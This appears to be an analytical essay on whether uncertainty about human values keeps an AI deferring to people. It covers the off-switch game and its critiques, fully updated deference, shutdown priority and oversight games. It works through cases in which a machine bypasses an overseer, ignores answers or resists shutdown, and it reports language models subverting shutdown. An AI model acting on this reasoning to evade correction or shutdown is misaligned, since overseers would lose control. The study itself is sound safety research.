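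The simplest version of their learner keeps a cautious estimate of which average outcomes are possible for each action. It chooses the action with the best estimated worst case, and widens the estimate when results fall outside it. It may never learn the full set, but the estimate doesn't need to include possibilities that the adversary never uses.

Robust bandits grew out of *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. It treats some uncertainty as *Knightian*, after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that there are no grounds for assigning probabilities. The agent plans for the worst case within that uncertainty. The theory's update rule also records the value the agent would have received if it had observed something else. In the two-urn example, the player therefore still bets after learning which urn it is, because the possible losses in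 one urn still offset the gains in the other.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working agent of this kind. In the main learning experiment, the agent has to learn which of two actions earns 1 point with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the action that earns points more often also occasionally loses 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a fixed probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one.

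| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior of 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, wrong prior of 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior of 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior in the dangerous setting and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it kept avoiding an action that was nearly always harmless.

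A less extreme prior might also have protected the Bayesian agent. The reported regrets imply that taking the better-scoring action loses 9.6 points on average when it is a trap, while wrongly avoiding it loses 0.4. An averaging agent that knew which action scored better would therefore avoid that action whenever it thought the world was more than 4% likely to be risky. The experiment used a prior of 1%, but a more cautious prior of 10% or 50% would have been a harder comparison.

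Very little of this work has been applied to learning values. The classifiers learn from labelled examples, the robust bandit learner is given the value of each outcome, and the infra-Bayesian agents receive their rewards directly. The most similar methods in reward learning, such as Lazzati and Metelli's, keep a set of possible reward functions without assigning them probabilities.

A credal reward learner would also need a set of likelihoods, because nobody knows exactly how reliable people are. Suppose staff who hold L pick patient A with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and staff who hold W pick B equally reliably. One answer of A would move the assistant's probability range for L from 0.4–0.9 to 0.5–0.97, instead of the 0.73–0.97 it would reach if reliability were known to be 0.8. The assistant could not yet rule out policy c, and it would need more answers before l was the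 best policy under every member of its set.

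## Does a learner that stays uncertain keep deferring to people?

A learner that can't find out enough about people's values may still be able to propose an action and let a person approve or stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that uncertainty about what people want gives a machine a reason to do this. A machine that is certain of its goal may instead have a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off. Their argument holds for only some kinds of uncertainty.

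### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a person and a machine that tries to do what is best for that person. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, while the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
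- It can propose the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational person approves if U is positive and refuses if it is negative, so proposing always yields the larger of U and 0. A machine that doesn't ask has to make the same choice whatever U is, so the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. The theorem states that proposing is never worse:

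E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The larger of U and 0 is never below either one, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, proposing is strictly better than either alternative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. A program called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's distribution for the hotel's value to her is uniform from −40 to 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the hotel is worth 30 on average when she does. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

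Even a confident machine gains something by asking. If Rob's distribution runs from −10 to 90, then Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The result depends on the person's decision carrying information about U. If lightning switched the machine off with the same probability whatever U was, waiting could never beat the better of acting and stopping.

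### Uncertainty that the person cannot reduce

In the game, the person knows everything the machine is uncertain about, but that may not be true of values. Suppose U = X + Y, where the person knows X but nobody can learn Y, perhaps because it depends on an unknowable moral fact. Suppose also that X carries no information about Y, and that the person and the machine agree on Y's average.

The person can't respond to Y, so the best they can do is approve when X + E[Y] is positive. This gives

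value of proposing = E[max(X + E[Y], 0)]

value of acting = E[X] + E[Y]

Both formulas contain the average of Y but not its spread, so the machine has the same reason to defer whether Y could be off by one point or by a million.

| X | Y | Standard deviation of U | Value of acting | Value of proposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 0 | 29 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 or −100, at even odds | 100 | 10 | 10 |
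| Uniform from −40 to 60 | 100 or −100, at even odds | 104 | 10 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 or −100, and the person knows which | 100 | 10 | 55 |

In the third row, the machine knows that X is 10 but not whether the action is worth 110 or −90. It is very uncertain but has no reason to defer, because the person would approve every time. In the second row, it is much less uncertain but gains 8 points by deferring. The last row has the same payoffs as the third, but the person can tell which value is correct and refuses when it is −90.

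A machine's uncertainty supports deferring to a person only if the person's decision would reduce that uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a machine's incentive to defer grows with the variance of U, the value of its action to the person, when U has a normal distribution, but this is because the person in their model knows U.

Suppose the hospital assistant gives L (save the most life-years) a probability of 0.8. Policy l, which suits L, then scores 8 on average, and the compromise scores 7. The assistant can propose l to the chief doctor, who can impose the compromise instead. If L and W are hypotheses about what the staff want and the doctor knows which is true, she approves l only when L is true. Proposing l then scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 on average. Proposing helps even while the ethics board bans discriminating questions, because her decision is a new source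 of information. But if L and W are hypotheses about what is morally right, and she knows no more about that than the assistant does, she approves l every time, so proposing it scores 8 on average, the same as acting on it directly.

People and machines may also disagree about the average of something that nobody can check. Suppose X is uniform from −40 to 60, and Rob expects Y to be 0 while Alice expects it to be −20. Alice refuses every hotel with X below 20, and Rob considers this a mistake when X is between 0 and 20. He therefore calculates that asking is worth 16 instead of 18. If Alice expected Y to be −40, asking would be worth 10, the same as booking outright.

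When proposing and acting are worth the same, even the smallest penalty for asking makes acting better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, prove that if communication carries a penalty, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They advise people who want to keep the off switch not to penalise the machine for asking. That would help in the hotel example, but in the third row of the table it would only make the machine indifferent between asking and acting.

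Designers might try to strengthen deference by exaggerating the machine's uncertainty. Exaggerating the spread of X would work but make the machine less useful, while exaggerating the spread of Y would have no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated the loss in usefulness for a machine that receives a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. The machine was most valuable to the customer when the uncertainty built into it matched its true uncertainty, and exaggeration did more damage when the machine had more actions to choose from.

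"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that the person is the machine's only source of information in its model. If the machine could learn what the person wants in some other way, it might disable the switch, find out and then decide for itself. Its deference might therefore last only while it has no other source.

### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They prove that a machine certain of the utility U has no reason to defer to anyone who might choose wrongly. An uncertain machine has to weigh its uncertainty about U against the person's mistakes.

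Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this comparison to five numbers. Let p be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if it is good, and b its average value if it is bad. Let e be the probability that the person refuses a good action, and f the probability that they approve a bad one. Then

value of proposing = p(1 − e)g + (1 − p)fb

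In the first hotel example, this equals 18(1 − e) − 8f. If Alice makes both mistakes equally often, asking is better than booking as long as she is wrong less than 31% of the time. If her only mistake is refusing good hotels, the limit is 44%. If her only mistake is approving bad ones, asking is never worse than booking, because at worst she approves everything.

Benavoli and colleagues object that this model treats someone who errs as trying to minimise their own utility, but with only two options, any mistake means choosing the worse one. A more serious simplification is that the formula makes mistakes equally likely whatever the stakes. Suppose Alice instead approves with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1U)), so that she errs mostly about hotels that hardly matter to her. She is still wrong about 14% of the time, but asking is worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same number of mistakes were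 spread evenly across all hotels.

In each of 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, a machine learned a person's utility function from 30 noisy preferences. Machines that kept only their best estimate of the function never deferred to the person, while machines that kept a posterior distribution over possible functions sometimes did, even when that posterior was only approximate.

### Answers that mislead

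Even if Alice never makes a mistake, Rob might misread her answer, or she might misreport what she wants. In Neth's earlier case, where Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, he does better by booking without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading. The more confident Rob is, the lower this threshold. If his distribution over the hotel's value to Alice runs from −1 to 99, one misleading answer in 10,000 is enough to make booking without asking the better choice.

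Neth uses this case to separate deferring from learning. Deferring means doing what Alice says, whereas a machine that only learns from her can overrule her answer. Suppose 2% of answers are misleading and Alice refuses. Rob then gives only a 16% probability to her liking the hotel, which is worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't. Booking is still worth 2.8, so Rob books it. Free information can't make Rob worse off here, but Rob has a reason to ignore Alice's answer after hearing it.

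Some learners may even refuse to listen. Neth cites Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. One version starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the hotel is worth 10 or −30 at even odds and Alice's answers are right 90% of the time. Booking without asking is worth −30 + 0.5² × 40 = −20 by this rule, so Rob would rather do nothing, which is worth 0.

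If Alice approved, booking would be worth −30 + 0.9² × 40 = 2.4, so Rob would book. But before asking, Rob can foresee a 5% chance of ending up with −30, a 50% chance of 0 and a 45% chance of 10. The rule values that prospect at

−30 + 0.95² × 30 + 0.45² × 10 = −0.9

so Rob does nothing and doesn't ask, although asking has an ordinary average value of 3. Refusing to ask is harmless here if doing nothing is safe. If treating a patient were the safe option and withholding treatment were the gamble, the same rule would make a machine treat the patient without consulting anyone.

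Neth adds that a learner may also avoid information if it has a credal set or gives some probability to updating its beliefs incorrectly. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should allow for incorrect updating. None of these learners would have a reason to refuse in the original game, where the person always chooses correctly and the machine carries out the decision automatically. Proposing is then at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the value of U.

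One reply to Neth is that a machine *should* ignore an answer that is probably misleading. He accepts that this can be rational if the machine's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers fail to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. In his more worrying example, also from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If it is confident enough in the plan and doubts people's answers enough, it goes ahead without asking.

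Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answer several of these criticisms. They show that a person has no incentive to lie to a machine that maximises that person's own utility, but this doesn't cover self-deception or several people competing for the machine's help. They also show that a machine can defer even if it only approximates Bayesian updating, but not that it is guaranteed to. For people who make mistakes, they prove only that deference is best when its expected value is high enough.

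### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original game also assumes that the person has all the information the machine has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and find that a machine sometimes does best by bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

In one example, a person wants to delete files and the machine has found some code for the job. The person knows the computer's operating system version, and the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

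| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the person approves on version 2.0, where the code is worth 2 on average, and refuses on version 1.0, where it is worth −1, so the overall average is 1. The machine does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person then knows that any code the machine asks about is modern, and can approve it on version 2.0 and avoid the crash on version 1.0, which raises the average to 1.75.

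If the machine could simply tell the person which code it had, it could always ask, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can report everything it has seen never needs to bypass the person. However, a little communication can be worse for deference than none. In the table below, the machine sees whether the situation is P, Q or R, and the person sees a number from 1 to 4. All 12 combinations are equally likely. (The table rescales their example and raises one payoff from 1 to 1.5, because otherwise a machine with two messages could do equally well by always asking.)

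| Person sees | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no messages, the machine does best by always asking. The person approves only after seeing a 4, and the average score is 2.5. If the machine can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the person whether the situation is P or Q, where a wrong decision can lose 10 points. In R, where acting can lose only 1 point, it acts without asking. The average score rises to 3.29, but the machine asks only two thirds of the time. With three messages, it can go back to always asking, and the average score is 3.46.

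Giving the person more information can also make the machine defer less. One variant of the file example has versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. When the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine always asks before running the code. When the person can see the full number, the machine runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

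Garber and colleagues worry about these cases, even though the person is better off in each, because the payoffs may leave out some of what people care about. A machine that maximises an incomplete measure of people's values might bypass people in exactly the cases where the missing part matters.

### Choices between incomparable options

People may also look unreliable because they had to choose between options they can't compare. Benavoli and colleagues model this with a person who has two utility functions. Suppose the hospital manager judges a hospice and a stroke unit by patients' comfort and survival. The stroke unit is the current plan. The hospice is 10 points better for comfort and 10 points worse for survival, so the manager considers neither plan better.

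Benavoli and colleagues assume that when the manager has to pick one, she combines the two standards using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. If her weight on comfort averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the hospice's advantage averages 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2, and she picks the hospice about 69% of the time. When one option is better by both standards, she always picks it.

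A machine that assumes a single reward function can't distinguish this from carelessness. It may conclude that the hospice is better by 1 point and that the manager gets this wrong 31% of the time. If it is certain of that conclusion, going ahead with the hospice is worth 1 and asking her is worth only 0.69, so it bypasses a person who has made no mistake. Uncertainty about her utility might restore its reason to ask, but won't necessarily do so.

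Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and having the machine learn several utility functions at once. One option then *dominates* another only if it is better according to every function. If the person can't compare the machine's proposal with the current plan, the current plan stays. They conclude that no other action dominates deferring if the person is rational.

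This result is weaker than the original theorem, in which deferring was the best choice. In the hospice case, deferring keeps the stroke unit, while going ahead is better for comfort but worse for survival. Neither choice is better on both counts, so the machine needs another rule, such as always deferring when undecided.

Averaging can also undo the result. Suppose a new plan is equally likely to be 10 points better for comfort and 1 point worse for survival, or 1 point worse for comfort and 10 points better for survival. The manager, who knows which, would find it incomparable with the current plan either way and keep the current one. But the new plan is 4.5 points better on average by both standards, so a machine that compares averages would adopt it without asking. To respect the manager's judgement, the machine would have to compare the plans separately under each possibility.

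### Giving shutdown commands priority

A machine could also obey a shutdown command whether or not it is uncertain about anything. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks, and ask what kind of utility function would prevent this.

A machine given any finite bonus for obeying will still disobey if enough tasks are at stake. Suppose the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 30. A machine that could finish three more tasks by blocking a shutdown would gain 90 points and lose 100, so it would obey. With four more tasks, it would gain 120, so it would block the shutdown. An infinite bonus would leave the machine unable to rank a better task above a worse one, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 20.

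Benavoli and colleagues instead give shutdown commands *lexical priority*. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers how well they accomplish the task only to break ties. This ordering is *non-Archimedean*, which here means that no number of completed tasks can outweigh one act of disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues prove that it makes the machine shut down when told to, keeps it from shutting itself down when told to stay on, and leaves its preferences between tasks unchanged.

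One recommendation is to build in the rule of deferring to people instead of having the learner infer it from their choices. If the data don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the learner can learn only which outcome people preferred more often. It may then conclude that people always want it on, or always want it off.

Absolute priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. A machine that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive, since every trip has some chance of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the command is clear and engineers can prepare for it, much as a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. But a machine might still sacrifice any amount of useful work to slightly raise the chance of receiving its commands correctly.

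The rule also covers less than the off-switch game. It makes a machine obey a command, but gives it no reason to propose an action and wait before anyone objects. The model takes the command as given, so it doesn't cover a machine that influences whether people issue one. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that a machine planning ahead might accept a loss now to gain control over the shutdown button later.

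## Could unresolvable uncertainty justify permanent human oversight?

The hospital assistant had a reason to defer to the chief doctor because she knew which of L (save the most life-years) and W (treat the worst-off first) was true. If some uncertainty about values never goes away, it might seem that machines will always have such a reason. The argument is:

1. Some uncertainty about values will never resolve.
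2. A machine that is uncertain about values has a reason to defer to people.
3. Therefore machines will always have a reason to defer to people.

If this argument worked, designers would not need to find the right values, or even a good prior, because the machine's uncertainty would keep people in charge. It fails because its premises are about different kinds of uncertainty. As the off-switch game showed, premise 2 is true only if the person's decision would give the machine information. That decision is an observation, so any uncertainty it would reduce is reducible, and premise 1 covers only irreducible uncertainty.

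The ethics board's ban is not an exception if the doctor knows whether L or W is true. No permitted question can distinguish them, but her first decision will, and after that the assistant no longer needs to ask her.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, and calls this the *problem of fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the institute's dispute with Stuart Russell, gives the example of a machine that thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to switch it off.

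The machine can now nearly rule out blue paperclips. Suppose the right product is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Guessing between the other two theories is worth 5 points on average, so the machine should accept shutdown if people would score more than 5 without it. With a thousand theories left, guessing would be worth only 0.01, and the machine should accept shutdown even if people were very inefficient.

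But the machine could stay on, find out what people want, and then make it. If finding out uses up 1 point, this option is worth 9, so the machine should accept shutdown only if people would score more than 9 without the machine. Adding theories to the list no longer makes shutdown more attractive, unless it makes finding out harder.

The same thing happens in the hospital if the assistant can question the staff. If W is true, proposing policy l, which suits L, gains 7 points over using it without asking, because the doctor responds by imposing the compromise. When L has a probability of 0.8, proposing therefore gains 1.4 points on average. If the assistant starts from even odds and hears four more answers favoring L than favoring W, the probability of L rises to 0.996 and proposing gains only 0.03 points. If asking the doctor deducts 0.05 points, the assistant then uses l without proposing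 it first.

Yudkowsky adds that a machine can foresee this and resist shutdown before it has learned anything. Suppose the assistant now scores 7 points a year with the compromise, while the staff would score 8 without the assistant. If only this year counted, it should accept shutdown. But if it expects to know by next year which hypothesis is true, and to score 10 from then on, staying on is worth 17 points over two years, compared with 16 for shutdown.

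Russell replies that staying on to observe is itself an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. If the machine might be blocking a railway line or using up something scarce, people may have a good reason to stop it, and it should let them. If observing is certain to be harmless, he sees no problem. This reply works as long as the machine treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that staying on would do harm. A machine that is already confident about why people reach for the switch may conclude that they are mistaken.

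If people's behaviour is uninformative about their values, the machine doesn't defer to them. Yudkowsky points out that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then averages over the remaining hypotheses and acts as if it had one fixed goal.

The assistant may have no reason to ask people even when their decisions are good but reveal little. Suppose the doctor always picks the compromise, which scores 7 whether L or W is true. Her choices are sensible but don't show which is true. The assistant can pick the compromise without her, so it gains nothing by asking.

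### Does it matter if the learner stops deferring?

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that the problem is a wrong prior, and that it is unreasonable to demand endless deference from a machine that has correctly learned what people want. If such a machine expects shutdown to make people worse off, it may well be right.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports an exchange in which Russell says the paperclip machine goes wrong only because its designers gave every other goal a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answers that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would end up with an average far from human values, even after the machine had gathered all the evidence worth gathering. The post concludes that they disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

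A prior that includes the truth isn't enough to prevent this, because the data must also distinguish the truth from its rivals. The hypothesis described earlier, that the staff want to save the *fewest* life-years and tend to choose the opposite of what they want, predicts the same answers as L. If L were true and the designers had set the odds at 99 to 1 against it, no answer would change those odds, and the assistant would end up trying to save the fewest life-years.

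Russell also argues that nearly correct values would be good enough. If people get 99.9% of the benefit they could have had, that is probably far more than they would achieve unaided. Whether a small error in the learned values has such a small effect depends on where the error is. Let U be the true value of each plan and U′ the learned value, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x is the best plan and x′ is the one the machine picks, then

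U(x′) ≥ U′(x′) − ε ≥ U′(x) − ε ≥ U(x) − 2ε

so people lose at most 2ε. But suppose the learned values are exactly right for 999 plans out of 1,000, the best of which is worth 100. The machine values the remaining plan at 101, and its true value is −1,000. The machine picks that plan. Being right about 99.9% of plans is therefore no protection when the machine searches all of them for the highest score.

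Even if a machine is uncertain about values, its designers still have the hard task of finding a learning method that leads it to the right ones. The uncertainty may be useful as a stopgap. If learning takes decades, the machine might defer to people for most of that time, while researchers improve their models of how people make decisions. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody would need to stop a machine with a perfect learning rule, but he worries that if the rule had one mistake, the machine wouldn't let anyone correct it.

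### Other grounds for oversight

In "The Off-Switch Game", Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left for later work the cases where a machine makes repeated decisions or has a wrong model of people. Uncertainty alone fails to keep a machine deferring in those cases, and other reasons for oversight last longer than uncertainty does.

| Ground for oversight | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| People know something that the learner could find out | Temporarily, until the learner finds out |
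| Nobody can find out the answer | It gives the learner no reason to defer |
| Values change or new situations arise | As long as this continues, but only at intervals |
| Designers doubt the learner's prior | As long as the doubt is reasonable and people can recognise serious errors |
| No fact settles the dispute, so someone must have the authority to decide | Permanently, though mainly over rules and not single decisions |

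### New information that never runs out

The original argument comes closest to working when uncertainty recurs. Suppose again that the hospital has a 10% chance each year of switching between L and W, and that the doctor always knows which one currently holds. Just after she confirms L, asking her again is worth nothing. A month later, the probability of L has dropped to 0.991, and proposing l is worth 0.06 points more than using it without asking. If asking deducts 0.05 points, the assistant should consult her about once a month for as long as the hospital's values can change, or more often if her answer will also guide later decisions.

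Unresolvable uncertainty about what people want gives the assistant a lasting reason to consult them, but not necessarily to obey them. Between consultations, the assistant still acts alone. An anonymous survey of the staff might provide the same information without giving anyone the power to stop the assistant.

The reason also depends on what the designers assumed. An assistant that assigns zero probability to people's values changing won't ask again. An assistant that judges every future year by today's values has a reason to keep the staff from changing their minds, because if L holds today, it expects a later switch to policy w to lose 10 points a year. Designers can avoid this by having it judge each year by the values people hold that year, but then it may not care how those values change, even when it influences the change itself.

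### Doubts that the learner does not share

Designers can have a reason for oversight that the machine lacks. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that the machine will end up with badly wrong values and lose 100 points by acting on them. People would notice and stop it in 60% of those cases. If its values are right, supervision loses 1 point through delays and mistaken refusals. Keeping the supervision is then worth

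0.05 × 0.6 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 = 2.05 points

A machine that assigns zero probability to this fault calculates that supervision loses 1 point, so it would remove supervision that the designers would keep.

With these figures, the designers should keep supervising until their doubt falls below 1.6%. A good record can lower that doubt only if a machine with the wrong values would have behaved differently. If the right and wrong values agree about every patient so far, a perfect record is as uninformative as the answers to questions on which both agreed. The doubt can therefore last as long as new kinds of patients keep arriving. But this reason for supervision also depends on people's ability to recognise mistakes. If they would catch fewer than 19% of the serious ones, supervision would lose more than it saved.

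Designers could try to build their own doubt into the machine by adding a hypothesis that everything else on its list is wrong. Suppose this hypothesis starts with a probability of one in a million, and that people object to the machine's plans half the time if it is true and once in a thousand times if it is false. Each independent objection then multiplies the hypothesis's odds by 500, so three in a row raise them to 125 to 1. Such a machine would still respond to repeated objections even after it seemed to have learned everything.

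This is an improvement, but the designers had to specify how often people object to a machine with the wrong values. If they specified the wrong rate, the machine could still explain the objections away, and its own calculations would not reveal the error.

### Who has the right to decide?

If no fact makes L or W right, more information won't settle which one the hospital should follow. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that moral disagreement leaves a *justificatory gap*. Knowing which rules were correct would justify building them into an AI system, but we are uncertain which are correct, whether any are, and how we could find out. Democratic approaches try to fill the gap with a political justification, namely that the people affected by the rules had a say in them.

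This gives people a reason to keep control even if they don't know more than the machine. Suppose the assistant could predict with 99.9% accuracy how patients and staff would vote on its policy. The prediction wouldn't replace the vote, because the result has authority only if people actually chose it. This reason therefore remains after full updating and can support permanent oversight. People could exercise that oversight by voting on the assistant's rules and keeping the right to change them, without anyone having to approve each patient's treatment.

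Steingrüber and Baum doubt that the democratic case is complete. It rests on the claim that an AI system's rules can coerce people, but whether they do depends on what alternatives people have. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce someone who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. Many differently designed systems would therefore weaken the case for democratic control. The case would remain strong in an emergency ward, where patients can't choose another system.

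Democratic procedures also need justification. A free and equal vote assumes that people should count equally, and any procedure rests on assumptions that some people may reasonably reject. Even when everyone accepts the procedure, they may agree only on rules too minimal to regulate an AI system effectively. If designers then add stricter rules, they are again imposing values.

Another objection is that experts could justify their choices with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as averaging over moral theories. This objection matters most for oversight because a machine could apply the same rule by itself. But averaging requires a common scale for comparing the stakes under each theory, and people can disagree about the scale too, so someone still needs the authority to set it.

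Steingrüber and Baum favour mixed arrangements that combine expert judgment, public participation and safeguards against AI monopolies. That seems sensible for the hospital, because doctors know more about survival rates but have no special authority over how to weigh life-years against severity.

### Building deference in

A good reason for people to keep control doesn't guarantee that a machine will let them. Designers may have to build in deference separately, for example by giving shutdown commands lexical priority. Telling a machine to obey may not be enough. In the shutdown experiment that Benavoli and colleagues cite, most of the language models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt usually takes precedence.

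*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) proposes giving an agent five separate scores and having it maximise their weighted sum. In order of priority, the scores cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. If the task is worth between −10 and 10 points, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 can satisfy the conditions for a single decision. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 86 points. The most the agent could gain in truthfulness, caution and task performance is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points, so it waits for approval.

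This works with finite weights because the task score has a limit. It still works after full updating because the deference score doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about people's values.

Nayebi's theorem for repeated decisions is more restrictive than it looks. Let γ be the discount factor. The conditions require the fourth weight to be more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the first four, and the first three are each larger than the fourth. This is possible only if

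8γ/(1 − γ) < 1

so γ must be below 1/9. A reward one step away then counts for less than about 11% of an immediate one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead, which are the ones with most to gain by avoiding shutdown.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent that someone might have tampered with, whether the agent will ever stop accepting correction. Checking a limited number of future steps is feasible, so inspectors could periodically renew a certificate of safety, but no general test could make it permanent.

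Max Harms wants deference to be a model's only objective, according to an interview summary by Robert Wiblin. Developers would reward models for behaviour such as shutting themselves down or surrendering power. Harms worries that current training rewards models for staying on and acquiring resources, whatever else the developers intend. His proposal avoids conflict between deference and other goals, but it leaves the model with no values of its own that could give it a reason to refuse a bad command.

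A machine can also learn when to defer even if neither it nor the person overseeing it is uncertain about anyone's values. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer to an agent without retraining it. At each step, the layer either lets the agent act or asks a person, while the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The layer and the person receive the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

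In their first test, an agent had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. Each unsafe step deducted 50 points, while asking for oversight and providing it deducted 0.1 each. If oversight always prevents the unsafe step, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe step is above 0.4%. The simulated overseer didn't know the way and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Unsafe steps still fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end the two players intervened in 28% of steps.

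The second test used tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One language model served as the agent's control layer, and another played the human. After training, the first model consulted the second in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers for future work.

They also prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, the person is no worse off whenever the agent benefits from acting alone in some situation instead of asking. But in their setup, designers have to specify which actions are unsafe, so uncertainty about values can become uncertainty about what to put on that list. If the list omits an unsafe action, the agent learns not to ask about it, and the person can't override an agent that doesn't ask. Oversight therefore disappears wherever the reward treats the agent's actions as safe.

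### Overseers who cannot judge or do not agree

A machine gains little by asking for approval if its overseer can't tell a good proposal from a bad one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes taking an item from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the plan is worth 430 points to the operator. If a bracket is broken, the plan will topple the stack and be worth −840. Only the robot can detect a broken bracket. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of one, so she expects the plan to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points on average and would approve it.

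The robot knows that the bracket is broken, but it also knows that the human would approve if asked, and asking deducts 100 points. It therefore goes ahead without asking, and the stack falls. If they had agreed that the robot would ask only when something was wrong, she would have taken the question as a warning and stopped the robot.

If the robot always had to ask, its requests would no longer give the operator this warning. Her estimate would stay at 49 points after each request, so she would approve the dangerous plans along with the safe ones. Constant oversight can therefore be worse than selective oversight, unless the robot also shares its information with her.

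Nayebi's agent always asks, so its truthful messages matter a great deal. Nayebi proves that an agent can accept correction without benefiting people, or the reverse. His guarantee of benefit assumes a vigilant overseer, who stops the agent whenever shutdown looks better on the information available. The warehouse operator meets this condition even when she approves everything, because the plan looks worth 49 points. If the robot told her when brackets were broken, she would stop those plans and average 301 points, not counting the deduction for asking. A guarantee that oversight does no worse than shutdown can therefore allow a lot of avoidable harm.

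Overseers may also disagree. If the chief doctor approves policy l and the ethics board forbids it, a priority on obeying people doesn't determine which of them the assistant should obey. The designers still have to decide who has authority.

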